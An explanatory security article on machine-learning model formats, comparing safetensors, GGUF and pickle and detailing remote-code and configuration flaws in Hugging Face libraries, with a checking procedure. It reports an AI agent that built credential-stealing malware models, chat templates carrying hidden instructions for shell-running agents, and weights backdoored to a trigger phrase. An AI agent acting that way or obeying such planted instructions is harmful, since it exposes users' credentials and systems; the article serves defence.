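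For older models, the automated tool made about 400 of the 418 commits. For new models, the default save format in transformers is the most likely reason that pickle's share is low among popular repositories. After November 2023, anyone who trained a model with transformers and saved it in the usual way produced a safetensors file, even if they had never heard of the format.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, because no study has compared similar developers with and without the new default. GGUF became popular in the same years, and Qin and colleagues count a repository with only GGUF files as free of pickle, so some of the decline is not due to safetensors.

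Wu and colleagues compared the most-downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that safetensors was slightly more common among the popular ones. The association barely counted as small by their standard (0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1), and it was negligible when they measured popularity by users' likes. Publishers don't seem to gain much attention by choosing safetensors, so its use is again more likely to reflect a default than a deliberate choice.

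Security still mattered, but mostly to the few people who set the defaults, and their decision covered users who had never thought about pickle.

### From Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation

The largest remaining pickle default is PyTorch's own `torch.save`, so a researcher who saves a model without transformers or a similar library will usually produce a pickle file.

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the repository, and the project has written rules for how outside contributors can become maintainers. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still run the project day to day and sit on its technical steering committee. The file format and the library's functions stayed the same, so users did not have to change anything.

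The transfer matters mainly because PyTorch's developers and Hugging Face's competitors have less reason to hesitate to adopt a format that no single company controls. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the transfer a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". The press release overstates the format's benefits when it credits safetensors with reducing the risks of model architectures, which a safetensors file doesn't contain.

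Hugging Face says only that the planned use of safetensors in PyTorch's core "may" happen. It has given no date and has not said whether safetensors would replace pickle as the default or be an option beside it. Replacing pickle entirely would be difficult because `torch.save` also handles nested training state and shared tensors. PyTorch could more easily use safetensors when a program saves a plain dictionary of separate tensors, and keep pickle for everything else. If the experience with transformers is a guide, far fewer people would use safetensors as an option than as the default.

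## Checking the code and configuration that come with the weights

Loading a model from a repository can run a stranger's code even if all the weights are in safetensors. The loading program also needs instructions for what to calculate with the weights, and for new model designs these are often in Python files in the same repository.

### Why weights need a program

Suppose a safetensors file holds two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. One program might multiply its input by A, set negative results to zero and multiply by B. Another might multiply the input by each matrix separately and add the results. Both would load the file without an error, but only the one that matches the training would give useful answers, and the file doesn't record which one that is.

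Transformers has built-in code for common architectures. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer models often use non-standard parts, such as their own attention mechanism (which relates each token to the others) or a new way of encoding the tokens' positions.

### From a configuration file to a Python file

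The repository of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, includes its own Python files. Loading it with transformers goes like this:

1. The user's program calls `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained` with the repository's name, and the library downloads `config.json`.
2. In that file, the field `auto_map` matches the library's general classes with specific ones. The entry for `AutoModelForCausalLM` is `modeling_deepseek.DeepseekV3ForCausalLM`. The part before the dot names a Python file and the part after it names a class in that file.
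3. The library checks the `trust_remote_code` setting. If the setting is off, the library uses its own code for the architecture. If it has none, it asks the user for permission or stops with an error.
4. If the setting is on, the library downloads `modeling_deepseek.py` and imports it. Python runs the file's top-level statements during the import.
5. The library creates the model from the class and fills in the weights.

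Hostile code can therefore run in step 4, before the library has read any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that the security company JFrog found on 24 November 2026. A fake Llama model had an `auto_map` that pointed to credential-stealing Python files. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to scan. Hugging Face gave no warning about this second model. It disabled the account's 13 repositories that day. The only victim JFrog found was the AI agent that had built the models, which leaked its own keys in a test.

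The setting asks for consent but doesn't isolate anything. Once the user agrees, the code can do whatever the user's account can do.

### How much remote code the hubs hold

Siddiq and colleagues collected repositories from five hubs and ran several code scanners on the Python files they found. Bandit and Semgrep look for insecure patterns in source code:

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Of those, flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
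|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |

The third column may include models that don't require custom code, although the study describes them all as requiring it. On the three large hubs, the study counted a repository if it had a `custom_code` tag or a file with a name typical of custom code, such as `__init__.py` or one beginning with `modeling_`. DeepSeek-R1 has such files, although transformers now has its own code for the architecture. The figures count repositories rather than downloads, so they don't show how often people run remote code.

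On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that month. Those models alone are a weak explanation, because the transformers library added built-in support for both families the same month, reducing their need for custom code.

Many Python files in a repository never run during loading, so the researchers kept only those that a load could reach from its usual starting points. This reduced 128,487 files to 67,009. They scanned the remaining files with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which follows data through a program. They also used YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware.

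The raw totals make the code look worse than it probably is. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false and are rarely a security problem. Bandit also reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords. It flags any text stored in a variable with "token" in its name, and tokenizer code is full of such variables, so most of these reports are probably false alarms. The same variable names may also have triggered CodeQL's 34,132 warnings about comparing secrets in a way that leaks information through timing. Those warnings made up 98% of CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face.

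Semgrep found 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly involving pickle, and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. So a model with safetensors weights may come with a Python file that loads a pickle.

YARA found no clear evidence of malware. More than four-fifths of its matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D drawing format. This suggests known malware was rare in these files, though a new attack would have no signature to match.

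For someone deciding whether to allow remote code, the author's intentions matter more than any of these weaknesses. An attacker whose code already has permission to run doesn't need a bug. The weaknesses matter later, when model code written by an honest but careless author handles input from strangers.

The five hubs offered limited protection when the researchers reviewed them in October 2025. Only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution, and PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository. None of the five isolated the code while it ran.

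### What developers think the setting does

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent, `trust_repo`, mostly GitHub issues and proposed changes. They found three recurring misconceptions:

- Some developers thought that the setting only let the library load metadata. A person who believes this has little reason to hesitate before turning it on.
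- Others confused it with pinning a revision, and assumed that doing one also did the other.
- Others expected it to work the same way for every architecture and library.

Many complaints were practical. Functions that wrap the ordinary loader didn't always pass the setting on, so a model failed to load even though the user had allowed its code. Some benchmark leaderboards forbid the setting. Developers avoided it by copying the Python files by hand or patching the library, which complies with such a ban but still runs the same code.

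### When the check and the loader see different files

Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, combines several networks into a pipeline. The file `model_index.json` names the pipeline's class, and a repository can supply its own class in a Python file. Before version 0.38.0, the library loaded a pipeline in two stages. A download function read the configuration and refused custom code unless the user had set `trust_remote_code`. The loader then read the configuration again from disk, determined which Python file to use and imported it without checking the setting.

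*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how the loader could find code that the download function had missed. Zaban and Shani work for the security company Zafran, which reported two of the flaws to Hugging Face in March.

In CVE-2026-44827, the download and loading stages treated a missing value differently. If a user doesn't name a custom pipeline when calling the library, the value is Python's special `None`. The download function treated `None` as meaning no custom code, but the loader inserted it into a file name, got `None.py`, and imported that file if the repository had one. An attacker only had to add a file with that name. The configuration could look normal, and the user still got a working pipeline.

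CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition. The library downloaded the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and each request fetched the latest version at that moment. If the publisher replaced a harmless configuration with a malicious one between the two requests, the library checked the first but used the second.

The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so an attack on one chosen person would be very unlikely to work. The odds are better with a popular repository. If 10,000 new downloads are spread evenly over a day, an average of 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035 of them are in the gap at any moment. An attacker would catch about one victim for every 29 switches to the malicious version, and could restore the clean version after each. Anyone who started a download while the malicious version was up would get the usual error, which might expose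 the attack.

OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) lists three more variants under CVE-2026-44513:

- If the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, the library checked the first repository's files and ran the second's code.
- If the model was in a local folder and the pipeline on the hub, the library never called the download function, so it made no check.
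- If a local folder contained custom code for one of the pipeline's parts, the library ran it, again without a check.

The last of these could catch a careful organization, since copying models to internal storage before using them is a common precaution.

Only the race depends on the gap between the two download requests, although Zaban and Shani trace every variant to it. The `None.py` flaw works even when all the files are already on the user's disk, and GCVE's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) classifies it as a string-formatting bug. All the flaws were possible because the check was in the download function and not where the library imports code. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check into the function that handles every custom Python file. NVD's *CVE-2026-45804 Detail* lists the race as fixed in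 that version too.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in transformers that affects people who have already allowed remote code. The library sometimes fetches the configuration from one commit and the Python file from a newer one, so a publisher could replace the code after the user had read it. The library prints a warning but still runs the new file.

### Configuration fields that lead to code

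A flaw in transformers itself, CVE-2026-4372, let a single line in `config.json` run code with `trust_remote_code` off. Its official record, GCVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), dates from 24 May 2026. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, the finders' own account, traces it to three design decisions:

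1. The library copied every field of the downloaded configuration onto an internal object, including fields meant only for the library's own use.
2. One of those internal fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for the attention calculation. The library ignored the public version of this field in a downloaded file, but not the internal one.
3. If the field's value had the form `owner/name`, the library treated it as a repository of kernels, which are small programs optimized for GPUs. It downloaded the repository as a Python package and imported it.

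The malicious code could be in a different repository from the model, so someone who listed the model's files would see no Python.

The record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security narrows this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that also have the optional `kernels` package. Its narrower range is more convincing because it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable path. The need for `kernels` also greatly reduces the number of people at risk. Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions over about six months, but only 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The second figure is less than 1% of the first, which is hard to reconcile with Pluto Security's statement that every GPU setup includes the package. The record's assessment of 26 May lists no known exploitation.

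Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, nine days after the report, but the CVE record appeared 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a kernel-related security issue without giving its severity. The fix blocks two internal fields by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside one official Hugging Face organization. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, since a list of forbidden ones fails if someone adds a dangerous field and forgets to list it. A list of permitted fields would be more work to maintain because new architectures keep introducing new settings, but any field missing from it would be blocked.

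Another flaw let a downloaded configuration file override the user's decision not to allow remote code. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and loads a second model as one of its parts. In transformers 5.2.0, the LightGlue code read a `trust_remote_code` value from the downloaded configuration and applied it to the second model, even if the user had turned the setting off.

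A less serious flaw affects transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. A repository can include its own text-generation code in `custom_generate/generate.py`. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), transformers saved this file on the user's computer before asking for permission. It didn't run the file without consent, but if the user refused, the file stayed in the cache. A later load that the user trusted might then use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 1 September.

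Some configuration systems call functions by design. In Hydra, a configuration library common in machine-learning research, a field called `_target_` can name any Python function or class, and the fields beside it supply the arguments. If a program passes a downloaded file to Hydra's `instantiate` function, the file has much the same power as a pickle, even though it is plain text. NVIDIA's NeMo library had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-23304), and the Keras flaw that let a layer description name arbitrary functions was similar.

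### A checking procedure

This procedure covers everything in a repository except the weights and the chat template, which need the checks described earlier. It assumes diffusers 0.38.0 or later and transformers 5.3.0 or later.

1. **List every file at one commit.** Use the hub's website or its programming interface, so that no library loads anything. Look in subfolders too, because diffusers repositories can hold Python files next to each part of the pipeline. A Python file in a repository for a common architecture needs an explanation.

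2. **Search the configuration files for fields that lead to code.** The main ones are:

| Field | Usual file | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_map` | `config.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` and processor settings | Names a Python file and class |
| `_class_name` | `model_index.json` | Names a custom pipeline if it is a list instead of a single name |
| `_attn_implementation_internal`, `_experts_implementation_internal` | `config.json` | Internal settings that don't belong in a downloaded file |
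| `trust_remote_code` | Any | Shouldn't be in a downloaded file |
| `_target_` | Hydra configurations | Names any function or class |

Values of the form `owner/name` should also be checked, since they may refer to another repository. Many are harmless records of which model the publisher started from. Code doesn't always need a configuration field in order to run, as `None.py` and `custom_generate/generate.py` show, so checking these values can't replace checking the file list.

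3. **Try the library's own code first.** Set `trust_remote_code=False` explicitly, so that the program stops instead of asking a question that someone may answer carelessly. If a current version of the library loads the model, nobody needs to run the repository's code, even if the model's page recommends turning the setting on.

4. **Pin an exact revision.** Use the full commit hash, because a publisher can move a branch or a tag. Pinning also closes the gap between the two downloads. An `auto_map` entry can also point to a file in another repository, by putting that repository's name and two hyphens before the file name. In that case `revision` doesn't cover the code, and transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`.

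5. **Read any code that must run.** If the repository is a fine-tuned copy of a known model, first compare its Python files with those of the original developer. Identical files need only one review, and in an altered copy the reviewer can concentrate on the differences. Follow the imports, since one file can load others. Model code mostly defines classes and does arithmetic on tensors, so network requests, new processes, access to environment variables and long encoded strings all stand out. Statements outside any function or class deserve the most attention, because they run on import. Bandit and Semgrep can point to suspicious lines, but a clean result means little if the author wanted to avoid them.

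6. **Isolate the load, and keep the model isolated afterwards.** Download the files first, then load them in a process with no credentials and no network connection, as when converting a pickle. With a converted checkpoint, the danger ends once someone has checked the new file. Remote code keeps running whenever the model produces output, so it needs isolation for as long as the model is in use.

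If the process must stay online, blocking unfamiliar addresses is not enough. The malicious models that JFrog found sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, using an access token in their code. A firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that must stay online download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

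### The case for remote code

Remote code lets people use a new architecture on the day its authors publish it. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, but transformers did not include code for its architecture until version 4.51.0 in April, so researchers who wanted to study the model with transformers before then needed the repository's code. If a hub banned such code, many authors would probably ask users to install a separate Python package, which would have the same access to the computer. The `trust_remote_code` setting at least makes the decision to run the code visible, and an administrator can search a company's programs for it.

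These advantages are greatest in the first months. After that, the library's own version is usually better, because its maintainers have reviewed it and one review covers every model of the same design. With remote code, each fine-tuned copy may carry its own copy of the Python files, which its publisher can change. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, developers repeatedly asked for models to be added to the official libraries so they could leave the setting off.

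Adding an architecture to a library takes time, and a rarely used one may never be added. Formats that store the computation, such as ONNX, need no Python code when standard operators are enough. The transformers library now makes an exception for GPU kernels from a single official organization, so users can get faster code without trusting every publisher on the hub. Siddiq and colleagues want hubs and libraries to run custom code in a sandbox by default. This would help most with models that no library supports, but a sandbox is hard to secure if the code in it can use a GPU.

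## Estimating how much risk a non-executable format removes

Moving from pickle to safetensors or GGUF stops a weight file from calling functions, but a downloaded model can still do harm in other ways. How much risk the move removes depends on which of those ways are open in a given deployment, so a separate estimate for each deployment is more useful than one general figure.

### The method

1. **Choose a comparison.** Decide what the program would load otherwise. Compared with an unrestricted pickle, the gain is large. Compared with a pickle that a current PyTorch loads with `weights_only=True`, it is much smaller, because the format then helps only if the restricted unpickler has a flaw or somebody turns the setting off.
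2. **List the ways a download could cause harm,** and mark each one as removed, reduced or unchanged by the format. Keep the effect of settings separate, since a colleague can change a setting next month.
3. **For each way that remains, write down what the attacker needs and what they would get.** They may need an unpatched bug, or a user who runs a command. They may get every password on the machine, or only influence over some answers.

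The table applies the second step, with an unrestricted pickle as the comparison:

| Way to cause harm | Safetensors | GGUF | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the weight file | Removed | Removed | Neither format has an instruction that calls a function |
| Parser flaws | Reduced | Unchanged or worse | The safetensors parser is small and in Rust, while most GGUF parsers are in C or C++ and have had memory errors |
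| Chat template | Unchanged | Unchanged | Another program runs it after loading |
| Repository code | Unchanged | Reduced | Programs that read GGUF usually have their own code for the network |
| Leftover pickle files | Reduced | Reduced | The risk disappears only if the program refuses to load pickles |
| Altered weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any number is a valid weight |
| Data hidden in the weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same |
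| Replaced download | Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither format proves who made the file |

Removing code from the weight file may reduce risk more than everything else in the table, because malicious code in the file runs as soon as someone loads it.

Neither format can detect altered weights. Someone can train a model to answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears, and its weights will still be ordinary numbers with valid shapes and offsets. Nothing in the file shows which numbers the original developer intended.

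A replaced download is just as hard to spot. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports a mass impersonation of models on Hugging Face, in which one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Comparing hashes helps only if the attacker doesn't control the place where the hash is published. Attackers can get into a hub's own systems, as they did in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face that Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. An intruder with enough access could replace both a file and its listed hash.

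Attackers can also use the weights to store malware. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the low bits of a model's weights. In a bfloat16 model, changing the lowest bit of a weight changes its value by less than 1%. A half-megabyte program has about 4 million bits, so storing one bit per weight would take fewer than one in 1,000 of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model. The hidden program does nothing until other software extracts and starts it. Quantizing the model would normally destroy the program, because rounding discards the lowest bits. The program would remain if someone rebuilt a GGUF file without its trailing bytes but kept the same weights.

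### A company and a hobbyist

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on a Llama model. The company uses transformers to load the model from a pinned commit of the original developer's repository, requires safetensors and keeps remote code disabled. The chatbot has no tools, so it can only write text.

A hobbyist downloads a GGUF model from an unknown publisher, loads it in a program based on llama.cpp, and connects it to an agent that can run shell commands without asking first.

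| Way to cause harm | What is left for the company | What is left for the hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the weight file | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parser flaws | An attacker needs a new flaw in a Rust library | An attacker needs a flaw in a C++ parser, perhaps an old one if the program is out of date |
| Chat template | Wrong or misleading answers | Commands on the hobbyist's computer |
| Repository code | Nothing, while the setting stays off and the library enforces it | Nothing, because the program doesn't run Python from the repository |
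| Leftover pickle files | Nothing, while the program requires safetensors | Nothing, because the program can't read pickles |
| Altered weights | Wrong or misleading answers | Commands on the hobbyist's computer |
| Data hidden in the weights | No software on the server extracts it | The agent could extract it and run it |
| Replaced download | Unlikely at a pinned commit, unless the original was bad | The hobbyist has no trusted original to compare it with |

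Much of the company's protection comes from its settings. The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 is a useful test because it attacked in three ways. According to ThreatRoundup, it contained Python files that stole credentials, two pickle files with the same code, and a chat template that tried to escape from Jinja's sandbox. Requiring safetensors would have stopped only the pickles. Turning remote code off would have stopped the Python files, and the sandbox in transformers would have contained the template. If the company had allowed remote code, the Python files could have copied the passwords and keys in the server's environment.

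The hobbyist gets the same guarantee that, by design, loading the weights can't run a command. But the agent is built to run commands that the model writes, so whoever controls the template or the weights can still reach the shell by influencing those commands. The timdedid models of November 2026 were made to do this.

Hiding an instruction in a template is a less reliable attack than putting code in a pickle file, so a non-executable format reduces risk. In agent tests by Fogel and colleagues, models often failed to carry out the hidden instruction, whereas a working pickle attack doesn't depend on the model following one.

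The risk here depends more on what the software does with the model's output than on which of the two formats it reads. If the hobbyist used a safetensors copy of the same model, the parser would be safer and the official library would reject trailing bytes, but a hostile template could still instruct an agent with a shell. If the company served the hobbyist's GGUF file in its chatbot, the template could cause the chatbot to mislead customers, but the chatbot would have no tool for running commands.

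For the hobbyist, making the agent ask before running each command, or running it in a virtual machine without credentials, would reduce the risk more than changing the format. The company should repeat its estimate if it ever gives the chatbot tools, because bad answers could then lead to harmful actions even if the weight file stays the same.

### If attackers change method

Blocking a kind of attack prevents less harm than it first seems to if the attackers move to another kind. Let a be the share of successful attacks that the format blocks, s the share of the blocked attackers who try something else, and q their chance of succeeding. The number of successful attacks then falls by the fraction

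a(1 − sq).

Suppose 80 of 100 successful attacks use pickle files. If a non-executable format blocks those 80 and the attackers behind them all give up, 20 attacks remain, a reduction of 80%. If half of them try another method and half of those succeed, another 20 attacks get through and the reduction is 60%. If all of them switch and succeed, there is no reduction. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured what share of attackers would switch or how often they would succeed.

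There is some evidence that attackers adapt, but it comes from one account run by an AI agent. After uploading the fake Llama model, the account uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how a tokenizer loader behaved. The code in its second malicious model, the one without weights, searched for the storage folders and database settings of a model-serving system. The first model had already used repository code, so the agent mostly dropped a method that scanners look for rather than discovering a new one.

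Another attacker still used pickle but packaged it in PyTorch's old TAR layout, which other researchers had shown could get past scanners. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe the attack, a fake Qwen2 model whose weight file was 10.2 kB instead of the expected 300 MB or so. Loading it opened a connection through which the attacker could send commands. Ali and Case know of no earlier real attack that used this layout. People downloaded the model 108 times in three days without a warning from the hub's scanners.

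The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem. Their makers used templates and trailing bytes, as one would expect of attackers who can't put a function call in the file. But they may have chosen GGUF to reach people who run models at home, and might never have considered pickle.

At least some attackers adjust to defenses, so it would be unwise to assume that s is zero. The evidence doesn't support assuming that everyone switches either. All 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main scan used pickle or a format that can contain it, years after safer formats became common. That could mean most attackers haven't switched, or that those who have are harder to find.

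### Why counts of malicious files can't settle it

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records the system calls made. They used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found the 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelShield supports 36 formats, but GGUF is not one of them. Because it looks for harmful system activity, it would also miss a template that only makes a model give false answers.

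The count depends heavily on the scanner. Of those same 41 models, ModelScan would have reported 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. In a sample of 10,000 models, these four scanners together flagged 565, but Ali and Case manually confirmed only 8 as malicious. ModelShield had found 5 of the 8.

People also disagree about what counts as malicious, so a total can count a researcher's harmless demonstration the same as a working credential stealer. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. They also ran ModelShield on an older collection of 84 models labelled malicious, 16 of which only printed text.

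These problems make it easy to reach opposite conclusions. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models in 145,000, or one in about 3,500. Düzgün's five malicious GGUF models were among 3.27 million repositories, or one in about 655,000, so pickle seems almost 200 times as dangerous. But counting only repositories with GGUF files raises the GGUF rate to one in about 45,000. If we also count only the real malware in Ali and Case's scan, their rate falls to one in 72,500, and GGUF looks worse than pickle.

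Neither comparison is sound. Ali and Case examined six weeks of uploads, while Düzgün examined the models still online on one day, after Hugging Face had removed other malicious models. The six weeks of uploads also include many models that can't contain a pickle.

Measuring the gain properly would take several things that no published study combines:

- A random sample of models from every format, weighted by downloads, because a malicious file that nobody loads does no harm.
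- The same checks on every sampled model, covering templates, repository code and behavior with tools as well as the weight file, with people reviewing some of the models that the scanners pass.
- A fixed definition that separates demonstrations from attacks.
- Repeated samples before and after a change, such as a library refusing pickles, and a comparison with a hub or library that didn't change.
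- Reports of successful attacks, and the later uploads of accounts whose first method failed. A hub is in the best position to collect the second of these.

Until someone does this, the marks in the risk table are better supported than any percentage estimate of the risk removed, because readers can check in the specification that an attack path is closed, but can mostly only guess how many attacks used it and what attackers switched to afterward.

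### The objection that "safe" misleads people

The name "safetensors" may lead people to trust the whole download. If they then skip other precautions, the added risk could offset some of the protection the format provides.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The participants rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running four short programs. Two loaded a Keras model with safe mode off or on, and two loaded a PyTorch model with `weights_only` off or on:

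| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Half of the eight people who still worried about Keras with safe mode on were security specialists. Safe mode also raised comfort more than the PyTorch setting did. This may be because it has "safe" in its name, or because the PyTorch users had to get the model's code separately. Of the 53 participants, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

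Digregorio and colleagues then showed that this comfort was partly misplaced. They found six ways to run code through Keras and Skops, a library that saves scikit-learn models without pickle and asks users to approve unfamiliar types. In two of the Skops flaws, the library checked one name from the file but used another, so a user could approve something harmless and loading the file would call something else. The researchers uploaded working exploits for both to Hugging Face, and the site labelled them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Yet it labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer.

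The study is good evidence about labels but only indirect evidence about safetensors and GGUF, which it didn't test. Keras and Skops use JSON to describe Python objects that the library must rebuild, and the flaws were in how it rebuilt them. A safetensors header describes only arrays. The advice to treat every shared model as code is sensible for a whole repository but too broad for a weight file that a program loads into a network defined in its own code.

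The survey also measured participants' feelings rather than their behavior. The researchers recruited its few participants through social media and personal contact. Some increase in comfort is justified, since loading a model with these protections on is safer than with them off. Nobody has shown that people who use safetensors go on to download riskier models.

Defenders of the format can reply that removing the easiest attack is worthwhile even if others remain. Once loaded, a malicious pickle can run its code without a bug, particular model behavior or further action by the user. The remaining attacks usually need at least one of these, or a permission the user could refuse. The format also protects people who don't know about the danger and so have no precautions to relax.

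If the format removed 60% of the risk of each download, as in the invented example, false confidence would have to lead someone to download 2.5 times as many equally risky models to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely for most people.

The objection is much stronger when a single decision can undo the format's security benefit. Someone who turns on `trust_remote_code` because the weights are in safetensors lets a stranger's Python run with the same access a malicious pickle would have had. Giving a model a shell because its file passed a scan can also undo the benefit.

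It makes sense to keep the format and make the label more precise. Users can work out what they still have to check from "This weight file can't call functions", but not from "safe". Hubs could also show "not checked" when none of their scanners supports a format, which would have prevented the false reassurance about the two Skops exploits.
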